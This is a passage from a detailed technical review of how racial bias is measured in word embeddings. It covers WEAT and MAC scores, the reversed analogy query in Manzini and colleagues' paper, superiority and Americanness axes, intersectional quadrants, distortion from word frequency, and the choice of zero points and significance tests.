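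In *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) compared the two measures on bias among Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They tested hard debiasing against conceptor debiasing, which dampens the directions associated with the groups instead of deleting them. A 0 in either column of the table means no measured bias.

| Embedding | WEAT | Distance of MAC from 1 |
|---|---|---|
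| word2vec, original | 0.395 | 0.118 |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| word2vec, conceptor debiasing | 0.171 | 0.004 |
| GloVe, original | 0.676 | 0.168 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 0.038 | 0.156 |
| GloVe, conceptor debiasing | 0.063 | 0.0003 |

Hard debiasing removes nearly all the bias measured by WEAT but barely changes the MAC score. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that it may introduce new bias that only MAC detects. A simpler explanation is that equalizing puts the groups at the same distance from neutral words, which brings WEAT close to zero almost by construction but doesn't remove any closeness to those words that the groups share. This would also explain why hard debiasing raised MAC so little for race.

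MAC is still used. *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) used it as the main measure for evaluating a new debiasing method because it extends WEAT to several groups. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed MAC with Bayesian models because it is an average of averages, which discards the variation between words.

### The analogy in the title

The paper by Manzini and colleagues is best known for its title, *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, but the embedding did not produce that analogy. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) reports that Manzini and colleagues confirmed they had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round. They had asked for the word that completes "caucasian is to criminal as black is to", the reverse of the title, and "police" was among the answers.

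Manzini and colleagues corrected the query in two later versions of the paper, which kept the title and replaced the examples. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them using the five embeddings from the original study, which differ only in their random starting numbers. Given "a is to b as c is to", the standard method looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

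The table gives the average position of the published answer among all possible answers, where 1 is the top.

| Published analogy | Version | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| caucasian is to lawful as black is to criminal | second | 2.0 |
| asian is to yuppie as caucasian is to hillbilly | second | 5.0 |
| asian is to laborer as black is to landowner | third | 3.0 |
| black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen | third | 211.6 |
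| christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone | third | 7,172 |

"Criminal" ranked second, behind "lawful", which was already in the query. The next answers were "defamation" and "libel", so "criminal" may have ranked high mainly because it is another legal term. Four of the six analogies in the third version did not appear among the top ten answers with any of the three methods Nissim and colleagues tried.

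Most analogy software also excludes the words in the query from the answers. In the Google News embedding, "man is to doctor as woman is to" gives "gynecologist" under this rule and "doctor" without it. The rule makes sense for grammar exercises, but it prevents the program from giving the answer that would indicate no bias. Without the rule, accuracy on a standard test of factual analogies falls from 0.71 to 0.21, mostly because the program repeats a word from the query.

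Schlender and Spanakis scored the title analogy by how close to parallel its two difference vectors are in the Google News embedding. It scored 0.07, compared with 0.38 for "cat is to kitten as dog is to puppy" and 0.26 for "woman is to homemaker as man is to programmer". They regarded scores above 0.15 as evidence that an embedding had captured an analogy.

None of this shows that the embeddings are free of racial bias, and Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings encode human prejudice. The versions of the paper differ only in their analogies, so the debiasing method and the MAC results have to be judged separately from those analogies.

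### Superiority and Americanness

Another way to handle several groups is to choose axes from a theory of how people see those groups, so that each axis has a meaning from the start, unlike a principal component. *Two Axes of Subordination* (Zou and Cheryan, 2017) proposes two axes for the United States, one from inferior to superior and the other from foreign to American. It builds on the work of the political scientist Claire Jean Kim, who used a similar pair in 1999 to describe the position of Asian Americans.

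The model puts the four largest groups in different quadrants. Americans treat white people as superior and American, Black people as inferior but relatively American, Asian Americans as relatively superior but foreign, and Latinos as inferior and foreign.

Zou and Cheryan first tested this with a national survey from 1990, in which 1,372 people rated each group's wealth and patriotism from 1 to 7. They then asked members of each group to describe a recent experience of racial prejudice. Assistants coded 380 of the descriptions without being told the writer's race.

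| Group | Wealth | Patriotism | Reports of being treated as inferior | Reports of being treated as foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.50 | 5.53 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Asian American | 3.74 | 4.35 | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Black | 2.89 | 4.51 | 49.6% | 0.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.87 | 4.19 | 33.3% | 32.0% |

A single Black–white line would miss some of the differences in the survey ratings. Asian Americans were rated 53% of the way from Black to white Americans on wealth, but below both groups on patriotism. Black and Hispanic Americans had almost the same wealth rating but differed in patriotism, and they differed far more in how often they reported being treated as foreign. Immigration doesn't explain that last gap, since 30% of Latinos and 32% of Asian Americans born in the United States also reported being treated as foreign.

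A single named axis can also combine different meanings. Asian Americans' reports of being treated as inferior often concerned athletic ability, which has little to do with wealth or occupation. About half of all the descriptions fit none of the categories, mainly because they were too vague.

People also differ in how they order the groups. In *Americanness Hierarchies*, Asbury-Kimmel surveyed white American adults and found that Republicans regarded Asian people as more American than Black or Latino people, whom they ranked about equally. Democrats regarded Black people as the most American of all. An embedding trained on texts by members of both parties would blend these views into one position for each group.

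### The two axes in a billion words

In *America's racial framework of superiority and Americanness embedded in natural language*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for this pattern in a word2vec embedding they trained on the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The corpus contains a billion words published between 1990 and 2019, in eight categories that include newspapers, fiction, academic articles, blogs and film subtitles.

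They represented each group by 50 surnames from the 2010 census. At least 70% of the people with each name had to belong to the group, which excludes the names that Black and white Americans share. Word lists defined the axes:

- superior ("intelligent", "rich", "law_abiding") and inferior ("lazy", "poor", "criminal")
- American ("democracy", "patriotic", "citizen") and foreign ("immigrant", "tourist", "outsider")

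Lee and colleagues computed every surname's WEAT association with the two ends of each axis. They divided each group's mean association by the standard deviation across its 50 names to get the group's position on the axis.

| Group | Superiority | Americanness |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.26 | 0.87 |
| Asian | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| Hispanic | 0.70 | −0.90 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The four groups form a quadrilateral much like the one in the theory. All are on the superior side, probably in part because the superior words appear about three times as often in the corpus as the inferior ones. Zero is therefore not a neutral point on this axis, and only the differences between groups mean much. The Americanness scores for Black and Asian people don't differ significantly from zero.

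Direct comparisons use WEAT effect sizes. Positive numbers mean that the group named first scored higher.

| Comparison | Superiority | Americanness |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| White and Asian | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| White and Hispanic | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Asian and Black | 0.48 | −0.45 |
| Asian and Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Black and Hispanic | 0.15 | 1.14 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the difference in superiority between Black and Hispanic people. On that axis, Hispanic people score slightly higher in the first table, but Black people score slightly higher in the direct comparison. The order can change because the first table divides each group's mean by that group's own standard deviation, so subtracting one row from another does not give the difference between group means.

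Asian people ranked above Hispanic people in Americanness (effect size 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.11), which the theory had not predicted. Zou and Cheryan had found no significant difference between the two groups in self-reported experiences of being treated as foreign, but in their 1990 survey data, Asian Americans were rated slightly more patriotic than Hispanic Americans (4.35 versus 4.19).

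Lee and colleagues suggest that the two axes affect each other, because Americans tend to see low-status minorities as less American. Across the 150 Black, Asian and Hispanic surnames, superiority and Americanness had a correlation of 0.31. The correlation could also come from the word lists. The 21 foreign words include "immigrant", "immigrants" and "immigration", and American writing about immigration is often about Latin America. The Hispanic surnames again include "Castro", along with "Chavez", which in many articles refers to the Venezuelan leader.

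The Black surnames have a similar problem. Only a few surnames have at least 70% Black bearers, and they include "Diallo" and "Mensah", which are West African, and "Jean-Baptiste", which is common in Haiti. These names may place the group closer to words for immigrants and make Black Americans seem less American than names like "Jackson" would. The results held at other thresholds, but changing the threshold can't add names that most Black Americans share with white Americans.

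Lee and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a measure that depends less on word frequency. All six differences in Americanness kept their direction. On superiority, the gap between white and Asian people was no longer significant, and Black people now ranked significantly above Hispanic people. The finding about Asian and Hispanic people is therefore more secure than the order of the four groups on the superiority axis.

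They also computed separate vectors for each category of text. Of 96 comparisons within a category, 85 did not differ significantly from the rest of the corpus. Eight of the 11 exceptions were larger gaps in newspapers or academic articles, possibly because these texts discuss inequality and stereotypes openly. For example, a sentence that criticizes films for showing Black people as criminals still puts "Black" near "criminals".

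### What each arrangement of axes hides

Named axes measure only the differences that researchers chose to name. Four groups can differ in three dimensions, so two axes may miss one dimension entirely. Lee and colleagues recommend also searching for dimensions without choosing them in advance. The table compares named axes with the alternatives for four groups.

| Arrangement | Axes or dimensions | What it can show | What it hides |
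|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | How a word divides two chosen groups | Whatever sets the other groups apart |
| One group against the rest | 4 | Which group a word is most associated with | Which of the other groups it is far from |
| Pairwise axes | 6 | A direct comparison of any two groups | Associations that both groups share |
| Joint subspace | up to 3 | Whether a word is associated with any group | Which group, unless the researcher adds the centroids |
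| Named axes | as many as the researcher names | What kind of difference separates the groups | Differences that nobody named |

An axis for one group against the rest runs from the average of the other centroids to the group's own. This is the same direction as the one from the overall average m:

gᵢ − (average of the others) = k/(k − 1) × (gᵢ − m)

The axes depend on one another because the vectors gᵢ − m add up to zero. In the equilateral triangle, a word lying exactly in the Asian direction from the centre scores 1 on the Asian axis and −0.5 on both the Black and the white axes. Both negative scores follow from the word's association with Asian people, so the one on the Black axis doesn't indicate that the word is hostile to Black people or excludes them. Adding a fourth group would move m and change every axis.

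Pairwise axes don't use the overall average, so adding a group doesn't change the existing axes. The same word scores 0.87 toward Asian on the Asian–Black axis, 0.87 on the Asian–white axis and 0 on the Black–white axis. But the number of axes rises from three for three groups to ten for five, and their results can be confusing to read together.

On the race axes in *Nature is resource, playground, and gift*, for example, "wilderness" is closer to white than to Latino, but closer to Black than to white. The paper calls this potentially confusing, because many Americans associate wilderness with white hikers. It suggests that the colonial association of Black people with nature may counteract this association, and that such opposing associations may explain why nature words as a whole scored near zero on the race axes.

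The two placements of "wilderness" don't contradict each other, however. They put Black first, white second and Latino third, and with the same white centroid in both comparisons the third axis has to agree:

(Black − white) + (white − Latino) = Black − Latino

If a researcher uses different words for "white" in the two comparisons, those words no longer cancel, and the three axes can give a circular order.

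A joint subspace keeps all the differences between the centroids if it has enough dimensions. Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, kept only the top component for each of race, gender and religion. One component could be enough for race, since they compared only Black and white names. But they had three groups for religion, and if these were equally far apart, one component would capture only half the spread between them.

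One of their methods then moves the groups to equally spaced points on a circle, so that none is closer to the stereotyped words than the others. Three groups form an equilateral triangle. Four groups would form a square, whose opposite corners are 1.41 times as far apart as adjacent corners. Placing four groups at equal distances from each other requires a third dimension.

### Race and gender together

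Stereotypes of Black women need not be stereotypes of Black people plus stereotypes of women, yet most race directions don't distinguish Black women from Black men. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) scores each word on a race axis and a gender axis, then uses the two scores to place it in one of four quadrants, such as "Black and female".

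Charlesworth and colleagues checked the method on 143 occupations, using American labour statistics. The embedding put 59% of occupations in the white male quadrant, compared with 48% in the statistics, and 9% in the Black female quadrant, compared with 5%. In the statistics, an occupation counted as white only if its white share exceeded its Black share by more than 50 percentage points, so mostly white occupations could count as Black. The embedding put individual occupations in the correct quadrant 57% of the time, which they report as no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 69% when they kept only occupations with a clear racial and gender make-up.

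They then applied the method to 100 personality traits. In GloVe vectors trained on web text, 59% of the traits fell in the white male quadrant and 5% in the Black female one. This is the best-known result, but other static embeddings gave different shares.

| Quadrant | GloVe, web text | GloVe, Wikipedia and other text | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
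| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

White men have the largest share in all three, but Black women rank anywhere from last to second. In BERT, white women had the largest share, with 45 to 61% of traits depending on how the researchers built the vectors. The shares also depend on where the axes cross. If the white group words are closer than the Black ones to adjectives in general, most traits fall on the white side whatever their meaning.

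Even with perfect scores, two axes can't capture everything about four intersectional groups, which can span three dimensions. The third is the interaction, the part of a group's position that its race and gender don't explain separately:

(Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

Suppose one word has an association of 0.4 with Black women and 0 with Black men, white women and white men. Another has associations of 0.3 with Black women, 0.1 with Black men, 0.1 with white women and −0.1 with white men. For both words, the average association is 0.2 higher with Black people than with white people, and 0.2 higher with women than with men. The words therefore have the same position on the race and gender axes, although the first word's association is specific to Black women and the second word's associations are the sum of a race difference and a gender difference.

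Measuring the interaction requires seed words for each combination, such as first names typical of Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Guo and Caliskan put such names into sentences for contextual models and found traits associated with an intersectional group but with neither of its parent groups. Names can't represent every group, though, since they seldom reveal someone's disability or sexual orientation. Language models can also represent a phrase such as "rich Black woman" directly, and researchers look for race subspaces inside them too. Four racial groups and two genders make eight combinations, and their centroids can span seven dimensions.

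## Distortions from word frequency, default whiteness and short word lists

Well-chosen seed words can still give a misleading race score. English texts mention some names far more often than others, and frequency alone can move a word toward one pole. Ordinary words may lie closer to the white pole on average, so a word with no racial association can score as slightly white. Many lists are also so short that one or two words can determine the result.

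### How often a word occurs

Embeddings place words partly by how often they occur, as well as by their contexts. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, showed this by shuffling the 1.2 billion words of English Wikipedia and training word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the result. Each word kept its frequency but lost its meaningful neighbours, so on average no two words should have come out more alike than any others. Yet frequent words still had high cosine similarities with one another, and in word2vec the first two principal components followed frequency. The link between frequency and similarity persisted across all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

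They then tested two race words from the Kozlowski list. In lower-cased Wikipedia, "african" occurs about 234,000 times and "european" about 380,000 times. By deleting or duplicating random sentences that contained "european", the researchers made versions of the corpus in which it occurred 10,000, 100,000 or a million times, while the count for "african" hardly changed. On average, these edits don't change how the text describes Europeans, but they substantially shifted the scores of 4,641 everyday words on the african/european contrast. In GloVe, common words moved toward whichever seed word was more frequent, and rare words moved toward the other one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with "she" and "he" and made "he" rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess".

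Part of the problem comes from cosine similarity. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, considered an idealised embedding that reproduces its co-occurrence statistics exactly. If the text associates a word w equally with two seed words x and y, then w · x = w · y. WEAT, however, compares cosines:

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1/|w|) × (w · x/|x| − w · y/|y|)

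where |x| is the length of x. Even if the dot products are equal, the result is zero only if x and y have the same length. Suppose both dot products are 4, w has length 2, and x and y have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so w appears to favour x. Earlier work had found that the squared length of a word's vector varies linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so WEAT treats a neutral word as neutral only if the seed words are equally common. Researchers use cosines precisely to stop frequent words from scoring high because of their long vectors, but the correction brings in a different effect of frequency.

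*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that "he" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and that "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues had thought that distortion from word frequency would often go unnoticed for gender, because they took words such as "man" and "woman" to be about equally common. When Valentini and colleagues shuffled the text, frequent words still received male scores in both word2vec and GloVe. They expect the same distortion for any lists whose seed words differ in frequency. Lists of Black and white first names usually do. For example, Caliskan and colleagues could not use 18 of their 50 African American names because they were too rare.

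### Rare names and regional prejudice

Differences in how often names appear can look like prejudice. Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name may therefore end up near negative words regardless of what writers say about people with that name.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-Black Bias across Regions*, ran into this problem when they tried to map prejudice in the United States. They had 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014, which they assigned to 214 metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets for a good embedding of their own, so the researchers first trained word2vec on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas. For each area, they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT with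 the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores. A higher score meant that Black names were closer to unpleasant words.

They compared the scores with five local measures:

- implicit bias, from the online version of the Implicit Association Test
- explicit bias, the difference in how warmly the same participants said they felt toward white and Black Americans
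- racial resentment among white survey respondents
- opposition to affirmative action among white survey respondents
- residential segregation between Black and white people

The table shows the standardised association between WEAT and each measure. The first row gives plain correlations. The other rows control for standard characteristics (poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region), for the Black share of the population, or for the share of Black names among all uses of the test's names in local tweets.

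| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black population share | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black name share | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

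Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign. Areas where white people expressed more racial resentment had tweets that looked less biased. Every figure in the first two rows is statistically significant, so a researcher who had looked only at implicit and explicit bias might have concluded that WEAT could detect local prejudice from tweets, even after a long list of controls.

Name frequency explains this pattern. Where few Black Americans live, Twitter users seldom mention Black names, the vectors for those names move closer to those of unpleasant words, and the WEAT score rises. In an earlier version of the paper, van Loon and colleagues report that the Black share of the population and the share of Black names are closely correlated, with one explaining over half the variance in the other. The opposite signs probably arise because the averages for implicit and explicit bias include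 participants of every race, so a large Black population would tend to lower them, while the two survey measures cover only white people.

Once the researchers controlled for the share of Black names, none of the five associations was significant, so WEAT added nothing reliable to a simple count of names. They conclude that WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare Black names were. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a weak link with segregation or explicit bias could still exist. With 214 areas, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant, and both of those associations fell just short after the control.

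The study explains differences between places. It doesn't show that frequency accounts for the whole gap between white and Black names that Caliskan and colleagues found in web text, since a gap could remain in every area after adjusting for frequency. But its findings suggest that comparisons between regions, newspapers or decades are risky whenever the texts differ in how often they mention the group.

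### Correcting for frequency

To reduce distortion from word frequency, Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing seed words of similar frequency for the two poles, or duplicating documents before training until the seed words occur equally often. They note that balancing is difficult with lists of several words, because a document that contains one name often contains others. A researcher comparing many texts can control for the relative frequency of the seed words, as van Loon and colleagues do.

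It is also possible to skip the vectors. Valentini and colleagues counted how often a word x appears near any seed word in set A or set B and computed

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

where P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a word from A. If "crime" makes up 0.2% of the words near African names and 0.1% of those near European names, the score is log 2, or 0.69, however often the names themselves occur. In shuffled text, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly toward men throughout. It is noisy for rare words and misses synonyms, so the researcher may need to add more seed words.

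Instead of cosines, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the relational inner product association, which projects word vectors at their original lengths onto the first principal component of the pair differences. For a single pair in an ideal word2vec embedding, it is a multiple of the same log ratio. Real embeddings depart from this ideal, so their associations can differ from those in the training text. The researchers did not test race, but they compared gender associations in Wikipedia with those in a word2vec embedding trained on it. For 200 neutral words, the average strength was almost the same, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and the female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. They attribute the increase to second-order similarity, which brings words together if they share contexts.

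*All-but-the-Top* (2017) adjusts the whole embedding by subtracting the average vector from every word vector and then removing a few of the leading principal components. These components often correlate with word frequency, so removing them should reduce the distortion. But if a component also carries information about race, removing it would discard part of what the audit is meant to measure.

### Neutral words on the white side

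A second distortion affects words that have nothing to do with race. Sociologists have long argued that many Western societies treat whiteness as the default. News reports, for example, may describe white people as "people" or "voters" but mention the race of others. If texts follow this habit, everyday words could lie closer to white names than to Black names in an embedding, and a race direction would then score those words as white.

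*Whose Centre Holds?*, by Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus, tests this with the African and European names the researchers had validated in their earlier study. They compared South African, Nigerian, Zimbabwean and Kenyan names with European ones, first country by country and then pooled, and subtracted the centroids. They used the Google News embedding, the South African news embedding and Wiki-News, a fastText embedding trained on 16 billion words from Wikipedia, web pages and news.

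For the neutral words, the researchers asked ChatGPT for everyday vocabulary, such as names for tools and places, and removed words with plausible racial associations, including "accountant" and "waiter". Five people then rated the remaining words from 1 (clearly neutral) to 4 (clearly racially associated), and the researchers kept the 180 words with an average rating of 2 or less.

The raters agreed no more than would be expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03). The researchers took this to mean that the raters' judgements differed considerably. Alpha can also be near zero when people rate almost everything as neutral, because small differences then make up nearly all the variation. Either way, the ratings give little evidence about which words were more neutral than others. The strict cut-off helps, but the main reason to call the list neutral is the words themselves.

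Negative scores lie toward the European, or white, pole. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with a random 80% of the pooled names, and the mean was on the white side every time.

| Embedding | Mean score of neutral words | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-News | −0.31 | −0.33 to −0.29 |
| Google News | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| South African news | −0.04 | −0.04 to −0.03 |

In Wiki-News, at least 99% of the neutral words fell on the white side with every set of names. The skew was far smaller in the other two embeddings, and with Nigerian names in South African news the words split almost evenly. The researchers had expected the skew to be strongest in the two news embeddings and weakest in Wiki-News, the general-purpose one.

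They suggest this is because Wiki-News was trained on relatively little text and because most Wikipedia contributors are white. The amount of text can't be the main reason, since the South African embedding comes from only 1.3 million articles. The training method may matter more. Wiki-News is the only one of the three made with fastText. When Valentini and colleagues made "he" rare in their fastText experiment, all words shifted toward "she". If African names are much rarer than European names in Wiki-News, the same mechanism would shift the whole vocabulary toward the European pole.

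The researchers found that frequency explained less than 17% of the variance in the neutral words' scores, with the strongest effect in Google News, and concluded that it accounts for only a small part of the skew. But explained variance measures only differences between words. A shift that moved every word's score by the same amount would leave those differences unchanged, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how much of the average skew comes from frequency. The list also consisted of common words, so there was less variation in frequency for a regression to detect.

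Their other test, which replaced the common words with 189 rare neutral ones, is more informative. Wiki-News still had a strong white skew, but the skew in South African news moved close to zero, and in Google News the words leaned modestly toward the African pole for most sets of names. So in two of the three embeddings, the white skew depended on using common words.

Positive and negative words also gave mixed results. In Wiki-News, between 85% and 96% of 192 positive words fell on the white side, as did most of the negative words. In Google News, both leaned toward the African pole, negative words more strongly. A default that favours white people should also place positive words on the white side in an American news corpus. Google News does not show this pattern, so the evidence for such a default is much stronger in Wiki-News than elsewhere.

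Even there, the names differ in familiarity as well as race. "Peter" appears much more often than "Thabo" in English texts, and everyday words might lie closer to any names that are common in English. Comparing common European names with Finnish ones, which are rare in English but belong mostly to white people, would help separate whiteness from familiarity.

### What zero means

All these results treat zero as the neutral point. Zero on a difference axis means only that a word has equal dot products with the two centroids, ā and b̄. It need not be halfway between the groups. The midpoint of the two centroids scores

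(|ā|² − |b̄|²) / 2L

where L is the distance between them. This is zero only if the centroids have the same length. In the earlier toy embedding, the squared lengths were 0.8 for "black" and "African" and 0.5 for "white" and "European", and L was 0.76. The midpoint therefore scored 0.20 toward the Black pole.

The average word also does not have to score zero. If μ is the average of all the word vectors and g is the race direction, the mean score of the vocabulary is μ · g, which is zero only if μ is at right angles to g or is itself zero. *All-but-the-Top* found a common vector shared by all the words in every embedding it examined, according to the review of earlier work in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024). Contextual representations have the same property. *IsoScore* (2021) found that the entries in GPT-2's average vector ranged from −32.36 to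 198.19.

A small non-zero average can therefore appear along a direction that has nothing to do with race. To judge whether −0.04 is unusual, a researcher could build many directions from random sets of names and see how far from zero the neutral words fall on each.

Centring the embedding, which means subtracting μ from every vector, moves the zero point to the average word. If the researcher scales the vectors to length 1 beforehand and doesn't rescale them afterwards, the effect is simple. The centroid difference stays the same, because μ cancels:

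(ā − μ) − (b̄ − μ) = ā − b̄

and every word's score changes by the same amount:

(w − μ) · g = w · g − μ · g

Suppose the average word in Wiki-News scores −0.31, the same as the average neutral word. After centring, the neutral words would average 0, and a word at −0.20 would move to 0.11, from the white side to the African side. Its position relative to every other word would stay the same.

Centring would therefore change any result that depends on which side of zero a word falls, such as the share of neutral words at the white end or the quadrants that Charlesworth and colleagues used for personality traits. It would not change the order of the words or the gap between two sets of target words in WEAT, because it subtracts the same amount from every word's score.

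Rescaling the vectors after centring has less predictable effects. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The whitening that Ono and colleagues applied also begins by subtracting the average vector. That subtraction alone would have left the gap between Black and white names unchanged, so the smaller effects they found must come from rescaling the space and recomputing the cosines.

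Researchers also have to choose which average to subtract. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) points out that most methods give every word in the vocabulary equal weight, whereas a frequency-weighted average represents the words people read. A vocabulary of a million entries consists mostly of rare words, so the two averages can differ considerably. In Google News, common neutral words leaned white and rare ones leaned the other way, so the choice of average could change which side an ordinary word falls on.

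The appropriate zero point depends on the research question. The average word is a sensible baseline for testing whether "lawyer" is more strongly associated with white people than other words are. A study of whiteness as the norm needs to measure the offset itself, which centring would remove without explaining.

### When one pole dominates

The two poles of an axis can also contribute unequally to the scores. *Whose Centre Holds?* measured each neutral word's closeness to the African names alone and to the European names alone, then checked how well each measure predicted the word's score on the combined axis. If closeness to one pole predicted the scores much better than closeness to the other, the researchers said the axis overshot, or exaggerated, that pole.

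In all 1,000 resamples of the names, the African pole dominated in Google News and the European pole dominated in South African news. The average differences in explained variance were large, at 0.53 and 0.58. In Wiki-News, the African pole dominated in only 59% of resamples, with an average difference of 0.07. In 87% of comparisons, the neutral words were more spread out around the dominant pole. The researchers read this as a sign that texts treat the group outside the norm less uniformly.

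Simple subtraction would produce much the same pattern. Suppose four neutral words have these dot products with the two centroids:

| Word | African centroid | European centroid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both columns average 0.4, but the African scores are twice as spread out, so they explain 80% of the variance in the differences and the European scores explain 20%. Whenever one set of numbers is subtracted from another, the set that varies more explains at least as much of the variance in the differences as the other set does. Exceptions like the remaining 13% can arise if the researcher rescales the centroids to the same length for the separate scores but not for the combined axis.

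On the Google News axis, a word's position mostly reflects how close it is to African names, while on the South African news axis it mostly reflects how close it is to European names. Two words with the same score on these axes may therefore have it for different reasons. Researchers can check this by reporting a word's closeness to each pole as well as the difference between the two.

### Short lists and significance tests

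With very short word lists, WEAT can produce large effect sizes and low p-values that mean little. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain". When "masculine" and "feminine" represented gender, "door" was more male, with an effect size of 2, the maximum. With "man" and "woman" instead, "door" was more female, again with an effect size of 2. When each target set contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. The p-value was 0 in both cases, but it was uninformative because two words can be split in only two ways for the permutation test.

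Researchers normally use longer lists, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that the tests still give false confidence because they treat each word's association, which is an average of cosines, as a single data point. These averages vary less than the cosines themselves, and dividing by their smaller standard deviation makes the effect size larger.

Longer attribute lists can raise the effect size even when the names are no more biased. Suppose individual cosines vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.08, about what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak observed among neutral words. A word's association then has a standard deviation of 0.04 with eight attribute words on each side, and 0.023 with 25. A true gap of 0.02 between two groups of names would give an effect size of about 0.5 with the shorter lists and 0.8 with the longer ones.

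They simulated data without bias to show how easily chance could produce a large effect. They took two groups of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words, and drew every cosine from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. One sample had a test statistic of 0.39, an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. A plot of the individual cosines showed no obvious difference between the groups. They report that around 38% of 10,000 further samples had an effect size at least as extreme.

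That percentage doesn't fit the set-up. The test statistic adds and subtracts 16 associations, each with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.16. A value of 0.39 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and a value at least that far from zero should occur by chance less than 2% of the time. An effect size of 1.27 should be at least as rare. In data like these, the permutation test's low p-value correctly indicates an unusual sample.

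The more serious weakness is that the test shuffles the target words but never the attributes, so a low p-value can't show whether the result would hold with a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, resampled all the word lists in the gender measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The Reddit forum on politics appeared more biased than the one on pictures, but after resampling the difference was probably not significant (p > 0.5). The programming forum was more biased than the politics forum even after resampling (p < 0.001).

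They also found that the measured bias shrinks as vectors have more dimensions. Cosines between unrelated words also shrink, since two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.14 in 50 dimensions and 0.06 in 300. Scores from embeddings with different numbers of dimensions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Race scores in a hierarchical model

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak proposed a Bayesian model that uses every cosine distance separately. They applied it to the race words and stereotyped roles from Manzini and colleagues, which give only 135 different pairs. They also added two control lists, one of neutral words such as "ballpark" and "rattlesnake" and one of descriptions of people that aren't racial stereotypes.

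For each race word, the model estimates four average distances:

- to roles stereotypically associated with that group
- to roles associated with the other groups
- to the control words about people
- to the neutral words

The model is hierarchical because it also estimates an average for each of the four categories and assumes that the individual race words vary around it. If the data for "caucasian" are sparse or noisy, its estimate moves toward the average for all the race words. For each distance, the researchers report the narrowest range of values that contains 89% of the probability.

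If the embedding had learned the stereotypes, "black" should be closer to "criminal" and "musician" than to "manager" and "engineer". In Google News and GloVe, the race words were not systematically closer to their own group's roles than to other groups'. In the Reddit embedding that Manzini and colleagues had used, the race words were closer to both kinds of roles than to either control list, but again there was no clear difference between the two.

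Reddit's race words thus appear near stereotyped roles in general, but not especially near the roles stereotyped for their own group. MAC can't detect this because it averages over all the roles, regardless of which group each is associated with.

Debiasing also pushed some cosines for control words further from zero. Manzini and colleagues had treated an average cosine of 0.108 between race words and roles as a sign of bias, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak counted how many individual cosines stayed within that distance of zero. After debiasing, the share fell from 67% to 55% for the control words about people, which had needed no correction, and from 39% to 36% for roles associated with other groups. The overall averages for a group's own roles and for other roles became equal, but mostly because of large changes for "asian" and "asia". For most other race words, the pattern changed little.

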